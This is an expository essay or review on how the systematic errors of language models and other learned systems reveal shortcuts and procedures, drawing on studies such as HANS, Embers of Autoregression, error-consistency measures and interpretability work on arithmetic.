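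In the real data, 56% of the errors fell on situations where at least seven of the 14 systems failed, compared with 16% after random reassignment. All 14 systems failed on the same 141 situations, when chance would produce none. The size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold, however. Situations where at least three systems failed accounted for 85% of the errors, but chance alone would give 78%.

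Noise cannot explain these results, but they don't show that the systems share a rule. Some situations may be harder than others in the same part of the benchmark. The test also counts only whether systems failed, not which action they chose (one situation had 31 options), so two systems could fail in the same situation for different reasons. The systems also aren't independent, because six of the 14 are either Qwen3.8-27B or built on it. Seven failures in the same situation may therefore amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

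Li and colleagues learned more from which wrong actions the models chose than from how often they were wrong. They generated 1,200 situations with a numbered list of four rules and told the models to apply the first rule whose condition held. JEV, a commercial model, made 251 errors. In 125 of them it skipped the correct rule and applied a later one whose condition also held. In 103 it acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant to the rules, and in the other 23 it took the default action although a rule applied. It never applied a rule whose condition was false, although nearly every situation offered at least one such rule. OpenAI Decisions, a similar product, had practically the same accuracy, with 250 errors, but in 149 of them it applied a rule whose condition was false.

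### What confidence adds

An error is less likely to be an accident of sampling if the model gave it a high probability. If a model gives a one-word answer a probability of 95%, about 95% of its samples will contain that answer, so reading the probability once gives roughly the same information as sampling many times. A high probability and a long run of identical answers are therefore not independent evidence. But a model that reasons before answering may reach different answers in different samples and still give each one a probability near 100%, because each answer follows from the reasoning it has just written.

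In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied confident errors. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after a short introduction, such as one in which the user sounds like a child who needs help with a school project. The model now answered some of them wrongly, and the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word), the gap in probability between the two most likely options for that token, and how much the meaning varied over repeated samples. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

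Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, from 9% to 43%, across several models, prompts and measures of certainty. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, many correct answers were below the threshold, so low confidence does not reliably indicate an error either.

To check whether the confident errors were noise, Simhi and colleagues compared the answers to questions given with two different introductions. They counted the questions that produced a confident error with both introductions, and divided by the number that did so with at least one. For Mistral on trivia questions, this overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for equally large random samples of its errors. The overlap was higher than chance for every model they tested. Confidence therefore helps to pick out errors that recur when the wording around the question changes.

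An overlap of 28% also means that 72% of the questions produced a confident error with only one of the two introductions. The model's confidence in one prompt poorly predicts what it will say when another prompt asks the same question. The overlap concerns individual questions, so it is not evidence that errors on different questions have a common cause.

Confidence scores also mean different things in different models. Mistral assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its wrong answers, while the version trained to follow instructions assigned at least 0.9 to about the same share. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 is therefore less remarkable from the second model, and a researcher should compare that probability with those of the model's other answers rather than with a fixed threshold.

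### When the answer key is wrong

An error in the answer key can look like a systematic mistake on all these tests. If the key is wrong and a model is right, the model will seem to make the same mistake every time, with high confidence. Other good models will seem to make it too, and better models would agree on it more often. Hägele and colleagues' decomposition would count the whole error as bias, since it assumes the key has no mistakes.

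Li and colleagues found faults in their own benchmark's answer key. In 303 test records, two or more objects were in the same place and the key named a different one from the text. The four strong systems they checked gave the answer in the text 98–99% of the time. They also calculated the best possible actions in three simulated environments. Depending on the system and environment, between 5% and 42% of the choices marked wrong were as good as the ones in the key. In one environment, this was true of 96% of the errors that GPT-6.1, a reasoning model used for comparison, made after reading correctly. Some of the clustering may therefore come from the key. But GPT-6.1's choices matched the key in 40% of the 141 situations that every fast system got wrong, so a faulty key is unlikely to explain all of those failures.

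In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, such as one that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty.

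The effect varied greatly between benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so 77% of the apparent errors came from the benchmark. The share was 48% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and only 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions. The method cannot find a faulty question if every model agrees with the key, but it removes the false errors that would otherwise look most systematic.

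After removing the false errors, Vendrow and colleagues found two patterns in the errors that remained. One involved questions of the form "What happened second: X or Y?" Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, correctly worked out which of two events came first, then gave that event as its answer. The researchers generated more questions of the same form, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small each got over 85% of them wrong. Guessing between two options would produce an error rate of about 50%. A rate this far above chance means that the models were responding to the order of the events, but choosing the earlier event instead of the later one. Some other models had no trouble with these questions.

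Vendrow and colleagues found a single example, described the class of questions it seemed to belong to, and then tested the description on questions they had not used to write it. That test makes the finding convincing, because anyone who reads enough errors will find some that look alike, just as a large enough catalogue of bugs will contain one that fits a pupil's answer.

They did the same with a stranger error. In one problem, 4,422 students need buses with six seats each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then said it had to round up to a whole number and answered 738. This happened more often when the correct answer had few divisors. On new problems whose answer was a prime number, the model made exactly this mistake 20% of the time.

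If those mistakes were spread evenly over the problems, the model would usually get each problem right, and Hägele and colleagues' method would count all the error as variance. Someone who gave the model any one of these problems several times would probably take the occasional wrong answer for noise. The pattern appears only when we compare the wrong answers to different problems and see that they are all too large by one.

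## How do researchers get from wrong answers to a learned shortcut?

Researchers looking for the rule behind a mistake usually work much as Vendrow and colleagues did, but with a few more steps. They collect a model's failures, group similar ones, propose a rule that would produce the wrong answers in one group, and write conflict items to test it. If the model answers as the rule predicts, they change the training data so that the rule no longer works, retrain the model, and see whether the errors go away.

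The proposed rule is usually a shortcut, meaning that it matches the intended rule on most of the training data but gives different answers elsewhere. The position rule for stars and moons was an example. Researchers also need to check the answer key before they group the wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports faulty reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge.

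### HANS and the word-overlap shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) took most of these steps in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, using the HANS test set. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the grammar, or by noticing that the first sentence contains every word of the second. A model that only matched words would get "The actor was paid by the judge" wrong, because that sentence has the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

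They proposed three shortcuts. Each is a narrower version of the one above it in the table.

| Shortcut | Answers "yes" if the second sentence is | Example where "yes" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." |
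| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." |

McCoy and colleagues got these ideas partly from the training data rather than from errors. The models had learned the task from MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. Only 2,419 had complete word overlap of the relevant kind, and "yes" was the right answer for 2,158 of them, or 89%. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negative such as "not" in only the first sentence, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negatives and keep the shortcut.

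For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five sentence patterns where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each pattern, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that could plausibly go together in any order, so that a model could not reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

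They tested four models, of which BERT was the most advanced at the time.

| Model | MNLI test | HANS, shortcut right | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT scored about 55% on HANS overall, but it was not guessing, because it got nearly everything right in one half of the test and nearly everything wrong in the other. A model that answered "yes" to every question would produce the same split, but it could not score 84% on MNLI, as BERT did, because many pairs there have a different answer.

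The questions were also hard for crowd workers, who got 76% right, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" (75%) or "no" (77%), so their mistakes probably did not come from these shortcuts.

The averages overstate how well the shortcuts describe BERT. The overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer both on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" and on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". BERT was wrong every time on the first kind but right 39% of the time on the second. It may have learned the shortcut with exceptions, or several narrower rules that together resemble it.

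### Did BERT lack a rule, or only the data?

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built from the same patterns as HANS, which made the training set about 8% larger. The retrained BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. DA still got only 26% on the pairs where the overlap shortcut fails. Its design ignores word order, so more examples could not teach it to tell "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge".

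BERT's problem was therefore at least partly missing training data. Other work had found that the same version of BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had this information but that training on MNLI had not taught it how to use the information when judging implications.

BERT could have got its perfect scores by memorizing the answer for each pattern instead of learning the intended rule. To check this, the researchers repeated the retraining several times, leaving out six of the 30 patterns each time and testing the models on those six. In one of these tests, BERT got every swapped pair like "The judge called the lawyer" right without having seen that pattern in the new examples. It had previously got them all wrong.

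This result is better evidence for a shared cause than the original errors were. If BERT's errors on each pattern had a separate cause, training on other patterns should not have fixed the errors on this one. The reasoning is similar to Gareth Evans's argument about a speaker who stops understanding a name and all the sentences containing it at the same time, except that here the abilities improve together.

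The results for passive sentences were very different. When the new training data included passive pairs with the answer "no" but none with the answer "yes", BERT's accuracy on the "yes" pairs fell from 100% to 0%. When the data included only the "yes" passive pairs, BERT got all the "no" pairs wrong. In each case, it seems to have learned to give every passive pair the answer it had seen in the new examples.

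So the retraining had replaced one shortcut with another. If an error disappears after retraining, the model can learn the right answers from suitable data, but it may have done so with a new rule that also fails elsewhere. Another test set is made up of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. On the pairs in that set where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, retraining raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long.

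Newer models can also respond to misleading details. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of physics problems with the same answer but different misleading cues. In 12 of 35 sets where the cue was an irrelevant variable, at least one version cut the probability of the correct answer by 39% or more. A lower probability does not always lead to a wrong answer. The test also counts the largest drop in each set, so some of these cases may reflect general sensitivity to wording rather than a particular shortcut.

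### Predicting errors from the training task

Researchers can also predict errors before seeing any. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, expected them to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was not.

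They also expected models to do better at common tasks than at rare ones. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It failed when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder but has no special use. It also decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 13, by far the most common shift on the internet. With a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

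These results are stronger evidence because the predictions came first, as with the new bugs that repair theory predicted. But the theory behind these results mostly predicts which questions a model will get wrong, while a pupil's bug also predicts the wrong answer. For example, nobody could have predicted the sentence about the apocalypse from the frequency of ciphers.

The theory also does not explain how probability affects the answer. A model might decode most of the letters and fill the gaps with likely words, or it might decode very little and write a plausible sentence of about the right length. Either model would do better on probable messages. Testing messages with one unexpected word could help distinguish these explanations, since a model that decodes most letters should get the other words right.

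In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than the older models, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

o1 often did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, partly because the tasks were too easy for it. It sorted lists equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when the researchers made the lists harder by using only words beginning with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order.

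Some of the evidence came from correct answers. When o1 made acronyms, it was right every time using the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time using the second letters, but it wrote far more reasoning for the second task. A researcher who looked only at its mistakes would have found almost no difference between the two tasks.

Questions with no right answer can also provide evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked small Gemma and Llama models which shift had produced a string of random letters. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, yet each model clearly favoured some over others, and the favoured shifts differed between models. The researchers describe each model as if it held prior beliefs about shifts, but stress that this description summarises its behaviour and does not assume that it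 stores such beliefs.

### Grammatical errors that begin early

If training produces these errors, researchers can also look for when they arise. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model of Meta's OPT type on 100 million words and saved copies of it during training. They tested the copies on BLiMP, which has 67 classes of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher average probability per word.

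In 24 classes, the model favoured the ungrammatical sentences overall both early and late in training, and in 23 of these it still did so at the end. It favoured the grammatical sentences at both stages in 34 classes, and switched to favouring them in the other nine. It never switched the other way. U-shaped learning is still possible, because the researchers compared only the first and last 30% of the saved copies and would have missed a temporary decline between them.

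They concluded that much of the model's grammar, both correct and incorrect, settled around steps 5,000 to 7,000 of the 30,800 training steps. The evidence for such a specific period is weaker than the averages suggest. Their preferred method dated the 24 persistent errors to step 5,542 on average, but it placed 15 of them at step 1,250 or earlier and five at step 13,000 or later. Their other method placed all 24 between steps 3,450 and 9,750. Most of the errors began in the first third of training, but not necessarily at the same time.

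Manna and colleagues suggest that the model first learns which words tend to follow one another, and gets stuck when these patterns favour the wrong answer. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. But "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English, so a model that looked only at neighbouring words would prefer the ungrammatical sentence.

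To see how widely this explanation applied, they went through the classes by hand. They set aside ten of the 24 persistent errors, five because the model barely favoured either kind of sentence and five because the test was poor. One poor test compared sentences like "Robert has saluted" and "Robert has gone to". The ungrammatical sentence has an advantage there because "gone to" is a common phrase.

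They judged that short word sequences favoured the wrong sentence in 12 of the 14 remaining classes, and the right sentence in all 30 of the usable classes where the model had been right at both stages. If so, the same shortcut could explain the model's successes as well as its failures, and its right answers in those 30 classes would be poor evidence that it had learned the grammar.

The researchers made these judgements knowing which sentences the model had preferred, and they had not yet tested them by building a model that uses only pairs of words. In one small test, they took a class of questions that the model got wrong with plural nouns and made the nouns singular, so that neighbouring words were enough to reveal the grammatical error. The model then strongly favoured the correct sentences, as their explanation predicts.

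### Grouping errors automatically

Sorting thousands of mistakes by hand is slow, so *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do it. ErrorMap gives the model a wrong answer along with the question and, where possible, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. The model identifies what a correct solution needs, finds the first major error, and writes a short label for it. It then groups the labels into categories and assigns each error to one.

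Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used ErrorMap on about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models and 35 sets of questions. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories of error. The most common are "logical reasoning error", "missing required element" (the model leaves out something the question asked for) and "computation error". The exercise was useful because it drew attention to missing elements, which they found were common but little studied.

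But errors in the same category can have different causes. The smaller-from-larger rule and the zero rule in subtraction would both produce computation errors. A single cause can also produce errors in more than one category. GPT-4's failure with 7/5 and 31 would be a computation error, and its count of 30 for 29 letters would be a counting error. McCoy and colleagues attribute both to the model doing better with what is common in its training text, since 30 appears in text much more often than 29.

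A language model may also find a pattern where there is none. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, gave five models short series of numbers and asked them to explain the pattern. When the numbers were random, the models gave an acceptable answer only 27% of the time on average, even though calling the series random counted as acceptable. The best model, o3, did so 52% of the time.

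The request made this harder by implying that there was a pattern to find. Asking a model to sort errors into categories has a similar effect. Newer models may be better at recognizing randomness, but researchers can check any model's categories by shuffling the errors, asking for categories again, and seeing whether the new ones sound just as convincing.

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) presents PALLA, an algorithm that proposes patterns in a model's errors and tests them. It collects the model's outputs and uses an outside program, such as a compiler for code, to find the invalid ones and group them by error message. A larger language model then writes a short program, called a filter, to recognize each kind of error. PALLA keeps a filter only if it catches some of the invalid outputs and rejects almost none of the valid ones.

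Some filters describe specific mistakes, such as one that catches programs in which Qwen2.5-14B changes the value of a variable after declaring it constant. Kim and colleagues learned filters for the programming language TypeScript from 100 problems and evaluated them on 50 others. The filters caught 99% of the invalid programs from Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 4% of those from Gemma3-12B, so some models' errors were much easier to describe this way than others'.

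The filters often transferred poorly between models. In MLIR, another programming language, they caught an average of 69% of errors from the model they came from and 24% of errors from other models. For summaries that leaked private information, the figures were 83% and 68%. We may learn more about a particular model from filters that work only on it, because filters that work on many models may pick up something that the task makes likely.

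An accurate filter may not identify the cause of an error. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, PALLA learned to reject any TypeScript answer that began with a blank space. This worked because such answers were almost always empty, but the space did not make them invalid, and the filter does not explain why the model left them empty. Blocking an error is also weaker evidence of its cause than removing it by retraining. A filter that rejects bad outputs will reduce errors whether or not it is related to their cause, and it leaves the model unchanged.

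### Simple questions for current models

Current models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, many of them about pictures, in groups of four that tested the same ability with different details. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results do not show how often models fail on everyday questions.

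A model that lacked an ability should tend to fail all four questions in a group, but this rarely happened. Gemini 4 Carbon had an 80.5% chance of getting a whole group right on four attempts at each question. If its failures on the four questions had been unrelated, the figure would have been only slightly lower, at 77.4%. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on just one question.

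But different models often failed on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced 11 failures in 324 attempts. These are all spatial reasoning errors, but a general weakness in spatial reasoning would not explain why one version was so much harder. To find the cause, the researchers would need to change that version one detail at a time until the models got it right.

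One kind of error in the exam suggests that the model has learned a shortcut, recalling the answer to a familiar puzzle instead of working out the one it was given. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either gave the solution to a well-known puzzle although the question had changed an important detail, or accepted a false premise. An altered riddle is a conflict item because its answer differs from the remembered answer to the original. Knowing the shortcut also helps researchers predict how a model will answer the next altered riddle, which they can't do from a label like "counting error".

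Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the cause of each error, and it attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Gemini 4 Carbon labelled the same errors separately and chose the same cause as Claude for 84% of them. The two models therefore used the labels in much the same way, but both could still be wrong about the cause.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied how much the models reasoned. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of groups it got consistently right fell by 42 percentage points for mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 points for visual ones. If its visual errors were mostly slips in reasoning, less reasoning should have made them much more common. The experiment suggests that the visual errors have a different cause from the mathematical ones, though it doesn't show what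 goes wrong when the model processes a picture.

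## Can mistakes alone identify the procedure inside a model?

Even a complete list of a system's answers may not reveal how it produces them. For example, mergesort and quicksort always put a list of numbers in the same order, but they use different steps. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two. Quicksort picks one number, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, then does the same with each group. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses these two algorithms to distinguish what a system computes from the strategy it uses.

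If we stop the two programs early, however, they give different wrong answers. Given 4, 1, 3, 2, mergesort has 1, 4, 2, 3 just before the final merge. Quicksort, if it picks the first number as its pivot, has 1, 3, 2, 4 after its first step. So we have good reason to hope that errors will reveal more about a procedure than correct answers do. But errors can distinguish procedures only if the procedures go wrong in different ways, and we also need to know which procedures to compare.

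The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more basic problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. He then defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has done fits both operations. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant plus all along.

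Including the person's errors doesn't solve the problem. Suppose they once wrote 52 for 27 + 35. They may have forgotten to carry, or they may follow a rule that matches addition everywhere except at 27 + 35. For any finite record of answers, right or wrong, we can write endless rules that fit it but give different answers to the next question. A researcher can ask for 68 + 57, and an answer of 125 rules out quus, but not a similar rule that departs from addition only above a million. Researchers reasonably deal with this by preferring simpler rules and testing the rivals they take seriously, but the preference for simplicity doesn't come from the errors.

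Kripke was mainly asking what makes an answer correct for a person who means something by "plus". That question matters less for a learned rule, because a network's weights already determine how it would respond to 68 + 57. We can learn more about those responses by asking more questions, but as the sorting programs show, even a full set of responses might not tell us the steps behind them.

### Do two systems fail on the same items?

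Geirhos and colleagues proposed comparing two systems by checking whether they get the same items wrong. They called their measure error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two systems agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, we expect them to agree on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the items by chance. The statistic κ measures agreement beyond that share. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items.

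Suppose both systems are right on 90% of 1,000 images. By chance, they would be expected to agree on 82% of the images, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Each system would make 100 errors, and the two would share 55 of them, compared with 10 by chance.

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with 16 convolutional networks. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. The networks' errors matched one another even more closely than people's did. But the match between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The researchers concluded that people and these networks very probably used different strategies.

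They described similar errors as a "necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies. Similar errors are not sufficient because two systems may both fail on a blurred image for different reasons. Whether they are necessary depends on where the errors come from. Two pupils who both know how to subtract, and who each make random slips on 10% of the questions, would have a κ of about 0 despite using the same procedure. Random slips alone don't seem to explain the result for people and networks, because people agreed with one another about which images were hard.

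The measure also ignores what the wrong answers were. One pupil might always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, while another writes zero in any column that calls for borrowing. Both get every question that needs borrowing wrong and every other question right, so κ is 1. But their wrong answers to each question differ, so a teacher who saw them would know the pupils had different bugs. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* similarly warns that coarse measures such as error consistency can hide details that would reveal a system's strategy.

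### The same wrong answer from different models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

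Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose every model chooses independently among the three wrong options, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Two models would then match 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Much of the 60% could therefore come from how people wrote the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributes this largely to options that were attractive but wrong. A student who partly knew the law might choose them too. Faulty answer keys could also explain some of the matches.

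Tempting wrong options are a much less plausible explanation for the agreement between one pair of models on Helm. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 3,000, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of these. The obvious explanation is a common origin, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection. Errors that match this closely are strong evidence that two systems use the same procedure, but they don't show what the procedure is.

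Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a version of error consistency that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products, which gives the chance that the models would choose the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. They average this chance over all the questions and use it as the observed agreement in the formula for κ, with an expected agreement that allows for the number of wrong options.

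They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, used the measure to compare only models from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend, and the cause is still unknown.

Errors that models share are also harder to detect. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Researchers who use one model to collect another's mistakes are therefore most likely to miss those the two models share, which may be the most systematic.

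### A hundred versions of BERT

Two networks can make nearly the same errors on one test and still have learned different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, the set of sentence pairs from which models learn the word-overlap shortcuts. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into an answer.

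On the standard MNLI test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Of the 9,815 questions, all 100 runs got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1%. Two systems with 84% accuracy would agree on about 73% by chance, so error consistency between the runs was at least 0.74. By this measure, the runs seem to use the same strategy.

BERT's results on HANS differed between training runs. On pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The run in the original HANS study got all such pairs wrong. Depending on the run, someone who had trained BERT only once could have concluded that it relied completely on shared words, or that it usually took account of who did what to whom.

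The 526 shared errors gave little sign of this difference. Some arguably came from wrong labels in the test, while others required world knowledge, such as how long a forearm is. A few involved sentences with many words in common, which fits the overlap shortcut, but because every run got those wrong, they couldn't be used to distinguish runs that relied on the shortcut heavily from those that didn't. The swapped sentences could be used this way because they were conflict items meant for that purpose.

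The difference also shows up in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs formed two groups. If we gradually change the weights of a run in one group into those of a run in the other, performance drops along the way, which doesn't happen within a group. The groups were essentially the runs that did well on the overlap items and the runs that did badly. This is evidence that the varied scores on HANS reflect a difference in what the runs learned, though it doesn't show how either group arrives at its answers.

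### Arithmetic from many small rules

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal components that cause a network's answers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this approach to study how language models do simple arithmetic such as 226 − 68. They analysed four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so produces the answer in one step.

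The researchers located the important components by activation patching. They ran the model on another sum, such as 21 + 17, and recorded each component's activity. Then they ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with the recorded activity. If the probability of the correct answer, 158, fell, or that of 38, the answer to the other sum, rose, the component mattered. They repeated this for each component and many pairs of sums.

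A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. Layers of neurons in the second half of the model then produced the answer there. To test whether these were the right parts, the researchers replaced the activity of everything else with its average over many arithmetic problems. The remaining parts kept 96% of the full model's performance, by a measure based on the score the model gave to the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough.

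Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or when a number fell within a certain range. No single neuron could calculate 158, but each raised the score of 158 a little, and together they usually made it the top answer. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91% of the important neurons to types of pattern they had defined in advance.

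The researchers tested whether the patterns mattered by turning off neurons. When they turned off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on sums that fitted that type's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Accuracy on the fitting sums didn't fall to zero because several other types also supported each answer. The researchers then chose neurons for each sum individually, using only those for patterns that the sum fitted. Turning these off reduced accuracy far more than turning off the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns.

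If Llama3-8B had a single procedure for subtraction, we would expect disabling part of it to affect all subtractions. The researchers found something closer to the many separate entries in one of Gareth Evans's theories of a miniature language, except that each entry covers a range of sums and the ranges overlap. Asking which rule the model uses for subtraction may therefore be a mistake, because it may use hundreds of small ones.

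The researchers searched for these components using only sums the model got right, to exclude anything that wasn't responsible for correct arithmetic. Their main findings therefore don't depend on the model's mistakes, which is a problem for the view that mistakes are the main evidence of what a model has learned.

The study's explanation of the mistakes is its least satisfying part. It compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones and tested two ideas. The first was that the model gets a sum wrong because too few of its neurons apply to it, but the sums it got wrong had more such neurons on average. The second was that the neurons raise the correct answer's score too little. The data supported this, but the difference was slight. We would also expect something close to this for any wrong answer, since a model gives one when the correct answer's score is too low compared with another's. The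 explanation doesn't predict which sums the model will get wrong or what it will answer instead, so it is less informative about errors than a pupil's subtraction bug.

### Looking one digit ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), another study of addition, started with the mistakes and predicted them much more precisely. People add from right to left so that they know what to carry, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. The paper proposed that models anticipate the carry by looking only one digit ahead.

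For 147 + 293, the first digit of the answer is 1 + 2, plus 1 if there is a carry from the tens. The tens digits, 4 and 9, add up to 13, so there must be a carry and the first digit is 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so there is a carry from the tens only if there is one from the units. A model that looks only one digit ahead therefore has to guess between 3 and 4. When adding two numbers, this happens only if the tens digits add up to 9.

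The researchers tested this on two models that write one digit at a time, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They wrote five sets of 100 sums and measured how often each model got the first digit right.

| Type of sum | Example | Is one digit ahead enough? | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | yes | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | yes | 100% | 99% |
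| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | no | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | no | 71% | 86% |

The errors fell almost entirely where the proposed rule has to guess. The last set is particularly good evidence because its sums involve no carrying. If carrying were the only difficulty, the models should have done well on 256 + 142 and badly on 252 + 163, which requires a carry.

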